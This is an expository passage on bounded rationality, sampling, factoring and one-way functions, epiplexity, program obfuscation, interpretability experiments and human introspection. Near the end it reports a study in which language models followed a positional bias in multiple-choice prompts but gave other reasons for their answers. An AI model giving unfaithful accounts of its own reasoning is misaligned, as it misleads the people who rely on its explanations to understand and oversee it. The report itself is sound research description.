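Thorstad prefers to judge each level separately. In one puzzle he uses, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although the right answer is 5. Thorstad says that relying on quick answers can be a rational policy for someone who can't check everything, even when it produces an irrational belief. On this view, a way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected value. A person could meet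 this standard without having calculated that she does, so she would not need to reason through every level. However, the standard doesn't answer her question of how long to think.

### Choosing a program in advance

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian optimize the program that makes decisions rather than each individual decision. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program the same machine can run would do better on average in the environments it will face. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, there are at most about 2<sup>67,108,864</sup> programs to compare. This number is finite, so at least one program must have the highest expected score at tournament chess.

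The definition automatically accounts for the time a program spends thinking, since a program that thinks for too long runs out of time and loses. The definition depends only on the program's behaviour, so a bounded-optimal program may have incoherent probabilities or none at all.

The best program depends on how delay affects the outcome. If each second of delay lowers the outcome's value by a fixed amount, Russell and Subramanian prove that a simple agent with a list of decision methods should run the one whose quality minus the loss from delay is highest, as in the parity bet. If there is a known deadline, it should run the best method that finishes in time. The choice is harder when the deadline is uncertain. They consider three methods, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and a deadline that is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds.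 The slowest method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected quality is 0.21. The expected quality is 0.25 for the 5-second method, and the same for running all three, fastest first.

Sometimes an agent can do reasonably well without working out how long to think. It can allow 1 second for its first attempt, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, each time running the best method that fits, and give its best finished answer at the deadline. Suppose the ideal method for the actual deadline takes t seconds, where t is at least 1. The first attempt long enough for that method has an allowance of less than 2t seconds, so the agent finishes it within 4t seconds of starting. On a machine four times as fast, it would therefore do at least as well as an agent that knew the deadline. Russell and Subramanian construct programs with this kind of guarantee for all the forms of time pressure they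 consider. These programs avoid the regress by accepting a constant-factor slowdown instead of seeking the exact optimum.

Finding the true optimum is hard, even for a chess program on an 8-megabyte machine. Bounded optimality therefore moves part of the regress to the designer, who also has limited time. But a designer does the work once for a program that may make millions of decisions, and learning or evolution can improve a program without anyone calculating which is best. This makes bounded optimality more useful for comparing designs than for advising an agent in the middle of a decision.

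*Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that cognition can change some of its own limits, so an agent that allocates its mental resources is also partly choosing what resources it will have later. For example, someone who practises mental arithmetic can get better at it.

### Resource-rational analysis

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply the idea of bounded optimality to human psychology, under the name resource-rational analysis. A researcher proceeds in four steps:

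1. Describe the problem that some mental ability solves.
2. List the methods a brain could use and estimate what each costs in time and effort.
3. Find the method with the highest expected benefit minus cost.
4. Compare this method's behaviour with what people do, and revise the assumptions if they disagree.

The analysis suggests that thinking of extreme events more often than they occur can be a good use of limited time. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* discusses why people remember a car crash better than their 2,476th safe drive home and give it more weight in their decisions, which psychologists usually consider irrational. Someone who can think of only a few possibilities will often miss a rare disaster if she considers each as often as it happens. If the disaster has a probability of 1/6, three possibilities drawn at random will leave it out 58% of the time.

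If researchers can adjust the list of methods and the effort each is assumed to take after seeing the results, they could make almost any behaviour look optimal. More convincing tests check whether people think more when thinking takes less effort or becomes more valuable.

### How few samples a decision needs

Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked people questions such as how long a cake will bake in total if it has been in the oven for 45 minutes. The typical answers were close to those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distribution of baking times, but individual answers varied widely. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei found that a simple method in which each person knows only about two cases also explained the data. They concluded that this method was not really Bayesian.

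In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) ask whether using so few samples might be the best policy. They consider an agent choosing between two options, one of which is correct. An ideal Bayesian picks the option more likely to be correct. The sampling agent instead draws k possible states of the world according to their probability given the evidence, and picks the option that is correct in most of them.

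If the more probable option has a probability of 0.7, the ideal agent is right 70% of the time. An agent with one sample is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58). The table gives averages over cases in which the more probable option's probability is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. In the last column, acting takes five times as long as drawing a sample.

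| Samples per decision | Share of correct choices | Average gain per decision | Gain per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.33 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 0.43 | 0.043 |
| Unlimited | 75% | 0.50 | 0 |

One sample provides two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Further samples improve each decision a little but leave time for fewer decisions. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than 10 times as long as sampling. They think a ratio near 10 is reasonable for most experiments, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a hypothesis may take a few hundred milliseconds. But if mistakes carry no penalty and a sample takes as long as an action, guessing is best. If each takes one second, an agent with 100 seconds could make 100 guesses and get about 50 right, or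 make 50 decisions with one sample each and get fewer than 50 right.

Taking more samples is worthwhile when each one takes little time and the choice has many options. With 32 options, the best number of samples reached about 75 in the range Vul and colleagues tested. Taking only a few samples can be dangerous when one outcome is much worse than the others. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, an agent that takes one sample would sample an empty chamber five times out of six.

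Vul and colleagues tested whether people use more samples when more is at stake by reanalysing 25 earlier studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay. For each study, they estimated from people's choices how many samples they seemed to use, and compared this with how much better they could have done by always picking the more frequent winner. The two were correlated (r = 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.81). This fits the idea that people think more when it matters, but the studies differed in many other ways, and nobody observed the samples directly. Both quantities also depend on how often the better option paid, so part of the correlation could come from how Vul and colleagues calculated them.

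The argument assumes that each sample is an independent draw from the exact distribution given the evidence. Vul and colleagues say that drawing one may take a lot of calculation and is probably slow. In some cases it is as hard as exact inference. In Cooper's network, if the evidence is that Y is true, a single sample contains values of the letters that make the formula true, so drawing it solves the satisfiability problem. One sample can be drawn in a reasonable time only if the problem has the kind of restriction that Kwisthout and colleagues ask modellers to state.

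## Information that is present in the code but costly to extract

In Cooper's network, computing the output from the inputs is quick, but working back from the output to the inputs can take impractically long. Multiplication has the same imbalance. Anyone can multiply 17 by 97 on paper and get 1,649, but someone who sees only 1,649 has to search for the two primes, even though only one pair fits.

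### Factoring a number

The obvious search divides 1,649 by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, and the seventh division succeeds. The number of primes to try grows exponentially with the number of digits, so people use a cleverer method for large numbers. It looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number:

1. The square root of 1,649 is about 40.6. Square the next few whole numbers and subtract 1,649. This leaves 32 for 41, 115 for 42 and 200 for 43.
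2. None of these remainders is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² differ by a multiple of 1,649. Since 41 × 43 is 114 more than 1,649, the same is true of 114² and 80².
4. 114² − 80² = (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194. Neither 34 nor 194 is a multiple of 1,649, so each must share a factor with it. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 / 17 = 97.

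The number field sieve, the fastest known method for factoring very large numbers, is an elaborate version of this. It collects billions of useful remainders, then solves an enormous system of equations to find a combination whose product is a square.

Factoring matters commercially because of RSA, an encryption system from 1977 whose users publish a product of two primes and keep the primes secret. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such products as a challenge to factor. A French and American team factored one of them, the 250-digit RSA-250, in 2020. LORIA, a French computer science laboratory, says this took roughly 2,700 core-years, so a single processor core would have needed about 2,700 years.

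Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) describes how Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Lu ran the number field sieve on graphics processors (GPUs), and AI coding agents helped speed up the software. He collected 13.85 billion remainders, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and solved a system with about 656 million rows. This took about 4,900 GPU-days, which he valued at $414,000. Multiplying the two 130-digit primes back together by the method taught in school takes only 16,900 single-digit multiplications.

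The largest challenge number factored so far appears to be RSA-896, which has 896 binary digits, or 270 decimal digits. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis factored it in September 2026 with help from Claude and up to 2,048 GPUs. The keys that protect websites usually have at least 2,048 binary digits. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's rate, that is more than 100 billion GPU-years.

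Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory does not measure this work. In it, learning that an event with probability P has happened provides log₂(1/P) bits of information, so a fair coin toss provides one bit. RSA-260 has only one pair of prime factors, so for anyone who knows the number, that pair has probability 1, and the $414,000 bought log₂(1) = 0 bits.

### Whether factoring is really hard

These running times are for the best known methods, and nobody has proved that no fast method exists. In November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company could factor integers in polynomial time. Sceptics had good reasons to doubt it, but no theorem ruled it out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that the paper Anthropic then published did not concern RSA.

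Mathematicians cannot even prove that their best methods are as fast as they seem. They describe running times with the expression

L[a, c] = exp(c × (ln N)<sup>a</sup> × (ln ln N)<sup>1−a</sup>),

where N is the number to factor. If a is 1, the time is exponential in the number of digits, and if a is 0, it is polynomial. The number field sieve seems to have a = 1/3, but the analysis relies on unproven assumptions. The best proven guarantee, from 1992, was L[1/2, 1]. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a paper by a Google AI system that claims to prove L[1/3, 105], a claim that mathematicians still had to check.

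Even if the proof is right, it doesn't put bank accounts at risk. For a 2,048-bit number, L[1/3, 105] is about 10<sup>1,921</sup> steps, ignoring smaller terms, which is far more than dividing by every possible factor would take. The improvement matters only for much larger numbers.

The difficulty also depends on the machine. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time, though nobody has built one large enough to threaten RSA. So how hard information is to extract always depends on the kind of observer and the methods she has.

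### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Multiplying two large random primes is the standard candidate for a one-way function. A function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- A program can calculate f(x) from x in polynomial time.
- If someone picks x at random and reveals only f(x), every polynomial-time program has a negligible chance of finding an input that gives this output. "Negligible" means that the chance eventually falls below 1/n<sup>c</sup> for every fixed c as the length n of the input grows.

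NP-hardness was enough to show that exact Bayesian inference is hard in the worst case, but a one-way function has to be hard to reverse for almost every random input. If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, the unproven assumption that Cooper's result depends on. A proof of P ≠ NP might still leave open whether one-way functions exist, because the hard cases could all be rare.

A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string. No polynomial-time test can tell this output from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that this condition holds exactly when no polynomial-time program can predict the next bit of the output from the earlier bits noticeably better than by guessing. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, and no one has proved that one-way functions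 exist.

Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and an observer has the generator's code but not the seed. She could find the seed by trying every possibility, but at a billion seeds a second this could take about 4 × 10<sup>60</sup> years. So although she lacks only 256 bits of information, she can predict the output no better than if she lacked a million.

Suppose she now watches the first 10,000 bits. Almost certainly only one seed could have produced them, so her information already determines the other 990,000. Her uncertainty about those remaining bits, which used to be partly empirical, is now entirely logical, but she is no better at predicting them.

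This resemblance to randomness is useful. Many sorting programs make random choices, which programmers supply from a pseudorandom generator. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a program must run about as fast as it would with real coin tosses. If it were noticeably slower, its running time would be a test that detects the generator, and by definition no such test exists.

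### What Shannon and Kolmogorov leave out

Shannon entropy is the average number of bits of information that a random source provides. The entropy of the million-bit output is at most 256 bits, because the seed determines the output. This bound is correct for an observer who can try every seed, but it doesn't measure how well anyone can predict the output in practice.

Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to a single string rather than a random source, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and stops. The first million digits of pi have low complexity because a short program prints them. The generator's output also has low complexity, because the generator's code followed by the 256-bit seed is a short program that prints it.

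Counting only programs that finish quickly raises the complexity of a string whose short programs are all slow. Here the generator is fast, so the complexity is still only slightly more than 256 bits. The observer's difficulty is finding the short program, and Kolmogorov's definition does not count the computation needed for that search.

Meyer, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Computational relative entropy*, review earlier attempts to account for the observer's limits. Yao asked how far someone can compress data if both compressing and restoring it must be fast. Johan Håstad and colleagues defined a source as having at least k bits of "pseudoentropy" if no fast test can tell it from a source with k bits of real entropy. The generator's output has at most 256 bits of entropy but a million bits of pseudoentropy. Cryptographers use such measures to show that something looks random, but a reasoner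 also wants to know how much she can learn.

### Predictive V-information

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure of this in 2020, in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*. They begin with a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use, such as all the neural networks of a certain size. A predictor gives probabilities for an unknown Y, either after seeing some data X or without seeing them. Its average loss is the average of log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the true value. The usable information in X about Y is then

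I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = (lowest average loss in V without X) − (lowest average loss in V with X).

For example, let X be two coin tosses, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. X determines Y, so by Shannon's measure X contains one bit of information about Y. Suppose V contains only predictors that multiply each toss by a weight, add the results and a constant, and turn the total into a probability with an S-shaped curve. Neither toss alone reveals anything about Y, and no weighted sum can show whether they match. The best such predictor always gives a probability of 1/2, so the usable information is 0.

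Adding a third number to X that records whether the tosses differ raises the usable information to one bit. The third number is calculated from the other two, and in Shannon's theory such a calculation cannot add information. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals Shannon's measure and the extra number makes no difference. The definition therefore captures what a bounded reasoner, unlike a perfect Bayesian, gains from thinking.

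However, the measure uses the best predictor in V and ignores the work of finding it, much as Skipper and Bjerring count a theorem as within reach whenever a short enough proof exists. It also needs a range of cases to average over, because for a single product, V may contain a predictor that happens to have the right primes written into it, and seeing the product then adds nothing. So the measure can describe how much people can usually extract from programs of some kind, but not how much one person can extract from her own code.

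### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues (January 2026) divide the information an observer encounters into time-bounded entropy, which looks random to the observer, and epiplexity, the structure the observer can learn.

Their definition uses the cost of sending data to someone. The sender first transmits a program P that gives a probability to every possible version of the data. With this program, the receiver can decode the actual data from a message of about log₂(1/P(X)) bits, where X is the data. A longer program may predict better and so shorten the message. Let |P| be the program's length in bits and T the number of steps it may take. P* is the program that minimises the total,

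|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

among all programs that finish within T steps, where E stands for the average over the data. Then

- epiplexity: S<sub>T</sub>(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H<sub>T</sub>(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))].

The table applies this to three sources of a million bits, for an observer limited to polynomial time, assuming the generator is secure.

| Source | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
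|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | 1 bit | very small | very small |
| A million coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | very small |
| Pseudorandom generator with a 256-bit seed | at most 256 bits | about 1,000,000 bits | very small |

Running the generator raises the time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to about a million, although the generator makes no random choices. Finzi and colleagues use the program AlphaZero to show that computation can also create structure. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The rules and the learning procedure take little space to write down, but the trained network holds megabytes of information about good play. Someone with unlimited time could derive all of it from the rules, so almost none of it is new by Shannon's and Kolmogorov's measures.

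It is harder to prove that a source has high epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the data's length. They concede that this growth is very slow, much slower than in some natural data. Their counting argument also doesn't provide an example of such a source.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training curve

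Nobody can search all programs that finish within T steps, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks instead. A network's weights take up a lot of space, much of which may hold nothing the network learned, so they use the fall in its loss during training to estimate how much it learned.

Suppose a network trains on four million tokens, the small units that make up a model's data. The network predicts each token before training on it, and the loss is log₂(1/p) as before. The average loss is 6 bits for the first million tokens, 4 for the second, and 3 for the third and fourth. The finished network would have needed 3 bits for every token. The excess loss during training is 3 million bits over the first million tokens and 1 million over the second, so the estimated epiplexity is 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line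 at the final loss.

Describing a separate set of 10 million tokens with the finished network takes another 30 million bits, which is the estimate of time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues repeat the procedure with different network sizes and training lengths, and choose the combination with the smallest total for a given amount of computing. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, because the loss falls at once.

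They admit that this method is not rigorous. It subtracts one overestimate from another, so the result may be too high or too low. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time limit. Their more careful method trains a second network on data produced by the first and counts the bits needed to specify that data, which usually takes 2 to 10 times as long. The simple estimates tend to be several times larger than the careful ones, but the two methods mostly rank the tested datasets in a similar order.

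High epiplexity also does not guarantee that data is useful for a particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a network has absorbed from the data, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task.

### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on rows of black and white cells like those of Wolfram's Rule 30. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Each dataset contained 100 million tokens. They compared three rules:

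- **Rule 15.** Each cell takes the opposite colour of its left neighbour. After 48 steps the original row has simply moved 48 places to the right. The models learned this quickly, so both estimates were low.
- **Rule 30.** The models made no progress. The estimated time-bounded entropy was as high as possible, and the epiplexity was close to zero.
- **Rule 54.** A cell changes colour exactly when at least one of its neighbours is black. The loss kept falling slowly as the models received more computing, which gave a moderate time-bounded entropy and a high epiplexity.

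In all three cases the first row determines the last, so the last row has zero Shannon entropy once the first is known. The rules are also equally short to write down. The experiment therefore shows that three descriptions of almost the same length can differ greatly in how difficult they are for a learner.

But the last row for Rule 30 is easy to compute. An ordinary program can do it with 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, which is far less work than running a language model. By the formal definition, an observer with time for those updates would find almost no randomness in the row. The estimate came out high because these networks, trained in this way, did not discover the short program, which someone with the code for Rule 30 already has. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how hard it is to learn a procedure from examples than about how hard it is to carry it out.

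### When Bayes' theorem fails

One-way functions also create a problem for a bounded reasoner who wants to be coherent. In Shannon's theory, learning x and then y gives the same total information as learning y and then x. Finzi and colleagues prove that this equality fails for time-bounded entropy if there are one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that only rearrange the strings of each length.

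Let x be a random string of n bits and let y = f(x), where f is a one-way permutation. If an observer predicts x first, she needs n bits for x and almost none for y, because she can calculate y from x. If she predicts y first, she needs about n bits for y, which looks just as random, and then extra bits for x, because she can't reverse f. Finzi and colleagues prove that the number of extra bits grows faster than any fixed multiple of log n.

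They also derive a consequence for Bayes' theorem: no polynomial-time probability model that handles f correctly in the forward direction can satisfy it. The reason is short:

1. The model treats every x as equally likely and is certain that y = f(x).
2. By Bayes' theorem, once y is known, the matching x must have probability 1.
3. Finzi and colleagues require a model to be able to draw samples quickly as well as state probabilities. A model that sampled x given y would therefore reverse f in polynomial time.
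4. That contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

A bounded reasoner who knows how to multiply has to be incoherent about products and their factors, unless factoring is easier than it seems or she refuses to assign probabilities to the factors. This incoherence arises without self-reference, whereas the LessWrong commenter who suggested that the two ways of calculating the probability of "A and B" need not agree had in mind a reasoner thinking about her own calculation.

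Finzi and colleagues looked for the same asymmetry in trained models, using eight steps of Rule 30, which some believe to be one-way. Models trained to predict the later row from the earlier one reached the best possible loss, but models trained on the reverse task did not. They also trained models on records of chess games, with the final position placed either after the moves or before them. Reconstructing the moves from the position takes some understanding of chess, while working out the position from the moves is routine. With enough compute, putting the position first gave both a higher time-bounded entropy and a higher epiplexity, so the models also learned more from the harder order. With little compute, the difference disappeared.

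### Code that hides what it does

Cryptographers have tried to build obfuscators, which rewrite a program so that it behaves the same but its code is as hard to interpret as a product of large primes is to factor. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues asked how much such a rewriting could hide.

Virtual black-box obfuscation is a strong standard for hiding what a program's code reveals. It requires rewriting the program so that anything a polynomial-time reader can learn from the new code could be learned almost as well by someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs. If every program had such a version, a polynomial-time reader given that version would learn almost nothing more from reading the code than from running it.

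Barak and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general. Their argument uses two programs that share two secret random strings, a and b, each 128 bits long:

1. Program C outputs b if its input is a, and outputs 0 for every other input.
2. Program D takes the text of another program as its input, runs it on a for a limited time, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Otherwise it outputs 0.
3. Someone with the code of both gives C's text to D and gets 1. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them, because the scrambled versions still do the same things.
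4. If a program that always outputs 0 takes C's place, D outputs 0. So she can tell at once whether she has C or the program that does nothing.
5. Someone who can only submit inputs has no text of C to give to D. To notice any difference, she would have to guess a, and each guess has a chance of about 1 in 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>.

They then combined C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect in the required sense. They built it only as a counterexample, like the contrary programs that defeat predictors. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but it leaves open which programs can be protected.

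Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time reader should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, the earlier program that reports whether the sum from 1 to n is odd could do all the additions or use the shortcut. If someone limits n to 1,000, pads the two versions to the same length and obfuscates them this way, such a reader could not tell which method the original used.

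For twelve years nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator. Sanjam Garg and colleagues proposed the first candidate in 2013, but its security rested on new and poorly understood assumptions. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied longer. Those assumptions remain unproven, and one of them would fail against a large quantum computer. The constructions have also been far too slow to use on ordinary software.

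Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed in 2007 that the weaker goal is, in one sense, the best anyone can achieve. Whatever a fast reader can learn from the obfuscated code, she could also learn from any other program of the same length that behaves the same way, so no such program would reveal less to her.

### What a reader gains from having the code

Even without elaborate obfuscation, a reader may learn little from a program's code, as a password checker shows. The program stores y = f(s), where f is a one-way function and s is a password of 128 random bits, and it accepts an input x exactly when f(x) = y. Every line is easy to read, and a reader can tell that at least one input will work. But finding such an input requires inverting f, and because f is one-way, having the code helps hardly more than being able to type guesses at a login screen.

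So complete access to a program's code may give a bounded reader little more than the ability to run it, even when the program is her own. She can predict her response to any particular input by running the code, which takes the usual amount of computation. But she may be unable to answer a general question, such as whether any input would make her do a certain thing, even if whoever wrote the code knows the answer.

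Being able to run the code is still useful. Someone who has a copy can try as many inputs as her computer allows without anybody noticing, stop the program partway through and look at its memory, or change one line and see what happens. An outsider who only watches the program's behaviour can't do any of this.

These examples don't show that ordinary code is this hard to interpret. Somebody chose f to make the password checker opaque, and somebody put the obfuscated program through a special procedure for the same purpose. Most programmers want colleagues to understand their work, so they divide it into parts with meaningful names. Even when a company distributes software without these names, skilled engineers can often work out a good deal of what it does. Brains and trained neural networks were not designed to hide information or to be easy to read, and even if one-way functions exist,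 we can't infer from that how hard brains and networks are to interpret.

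## Experiments on reading complete descriptions and on self-prediction

Engineers understand an ordinary microprocessor at every level, from its instructions down to its transistors. Scientists can therefore test their methods for studying brains by applying them to a microprocessor and comparing the results with the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording ran such a test on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer.

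### A chip with every transistor visible

A project called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several of these chips, photographed the silicon through a microscope and mapped the connections between 3,510 transistors. A simulator built from this map gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip starts the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording therefore had a complete description that they could run, and they wanted to know whether standard methods from neuroscience would turn it into an explanation of how the chip works.

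Neuroscientists often infer what part of a brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording imitated this by forcing one transistor at a time to stay switched on, then checking whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were each necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. Damaging any of the others made no difference.

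Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and the games differ in which circuits they need to start. No transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, though someone could conclude that the chip contains "Donkey Kong transistors". The other methods also found real patterns that were easy to misread.

| Method | Finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is physically only one type |
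| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that look like brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | In Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results, does not affect the other registers | It does affect them |
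| Reduce all the activity to six basic patterns | Some patterns follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes |

An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuits that carry it out, stores the result and starts again. None of the methods led to this explanation, although Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of the whole chip and could damage any part of it.

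The failure shows only that these methods, used in this way, did not interpret the chip, which its designers and many students understand. Most of the methods looked for patterns in the chip's activity instead of tracing its circuits, and the only behaviour available was three games starting up. Jonas and Kording think that damaging transistors would have revealed more if they could have controlled which instructions the chip was executing. If the chip had repeated one addition, for example, the transistors needed for adding would have stood out. They also note that someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

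Jonas and Kording say that the differences between brains and processors call for care in generalising, but they point out that these differences mostly make the chip the easier case. The chip has one kind of transistor and behaves in exactly the same way every time, whereas a human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that analysing a complete brain scan with these methods would explain the brain, but no reason to think that better methods would fail.

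### The price of a proof about a small network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a trained neural network's weights, the numbers that training set, to try to work out what algorithm the network uses. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation such an understanding saves.

Researchers trained 151 very small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 16.8 million) inputs, which anyone can prove by running each network on every input.

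The weights showed that all the networks work roughly the same way. A network gives each of the four numbers a share of its attention and then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their shares. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its share by about 3.4. If the input is 5, 60, 12 and 58, then 60 gets about 12 times as much attention as 58, and the output is 60.

This understanding makes a shorter proof possible:

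1. The order of the numbers hardly matters, so the proof can assume the least favourable order instead of checking each one.
2. For a network of this kind, Gross and colleagues prove that if it handles certain simpler inputs correctly, it must also handle the full input correctly. Each simpler input contains at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other.
3. So it is enough to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64<sup>3</sup>, or 262,144, apart from how often each number occurs.
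4. If the proof can't establish that the network gets an input right, it counts that input as a mistake.

The last step keeps the guarantee valid but makes the guaranteed accuracy lower than the true accuracy. Even shorter proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers but must make more pessimistic assumptions. These figures are averages for the 151 networks, with arithmetic operation counts rounded to a power of 2.

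| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2<sup>47</sup> (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, without a method for adding up errors more tightly | 2<sup>21</sup> (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

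The first piece of understanding reduces the work by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next reduction is only sixteenfold and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies in all, and the shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs that used the same simplified picture of the attention pattern, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the picture more closely.

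The guarantees are weak because of small irregularities in the weights that follow no pattern anyone has found. In practice these mostly cancel out or do no harm, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would be a serious obstacle in networks with many layers.

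The operation counts in the table cover only the final check, not the time researchers spent working out the algorithm and devising the proofs. Someone who wants only an estimate of the accuracy could test 10,000 random inputs and would usually get within 0.06 percentage points of the true figure. But a random test can miss a rare kind of input on which the network always fails, whereas the proof covers every input and so counts any such failures.

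Later work has extended the method to other tasks, where it saves less computation. In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. Their check took about 30% as long as running every input, and guaranteed that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) proposes using such proofs to judge explanations of any network. A checking program uses the explanation to prove a guarantee, and a better explanation should produce a stronger guarantee with less computation. This gives researchers a way to compare two interpretations of the same weights, although nobody has shown that it is practical for a network the size of a modern language model.

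### What people can say about their own choices

People predict and explain their own behaviour without reading a description of their brains. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often do this without direct access to the causes of their behaviour. In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, no shoppers mentioned position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

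*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares experiments of this kind with similar findings about language models. In one language-model experiment, the prompt contained multiple-choice examples in which the first answer was always correct. The models then tended to pick the first answer to a new question, but usually gave other reasons for the choice.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour using common ideas about what usually causes it. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows had participants judge a job applicant from a file. The researchers varied facts in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee during her interview. Afterwards the participants estimated how much each fact had influenced their judgements. People who had never judged the applicant guessed how much each fact would influence such judgements. The two sets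 of estimates were very similar, and for most of the judgements neither matched the facts' actual influence.

In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson were asking shoppers about something the shoppers could not have observed. Each shopper made only one choice, but the researchers could see the effect of position only by comparing many shoppers. A shopper might also have looked at the pairs from left to right and found the last one slightly softer. "It felt softer" would then be an accurate report of one step in her decision, even though she was wrong about why.

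A later experiment suggests that people can report more about their choices if someone helps them. Petter Johansson and colleagues had shown people two photographs of faces, asked which they preferred, and then secretly handed them the other one. In about 80% of cases, people failed to notice and explained a choice they had not made. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated this in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first guided the participant through a careful description of how she had decided. With this help, participants noticed the swap about 80% of the time. This shows that they remembered more about the choice, but not that they knew what had caused their preference.

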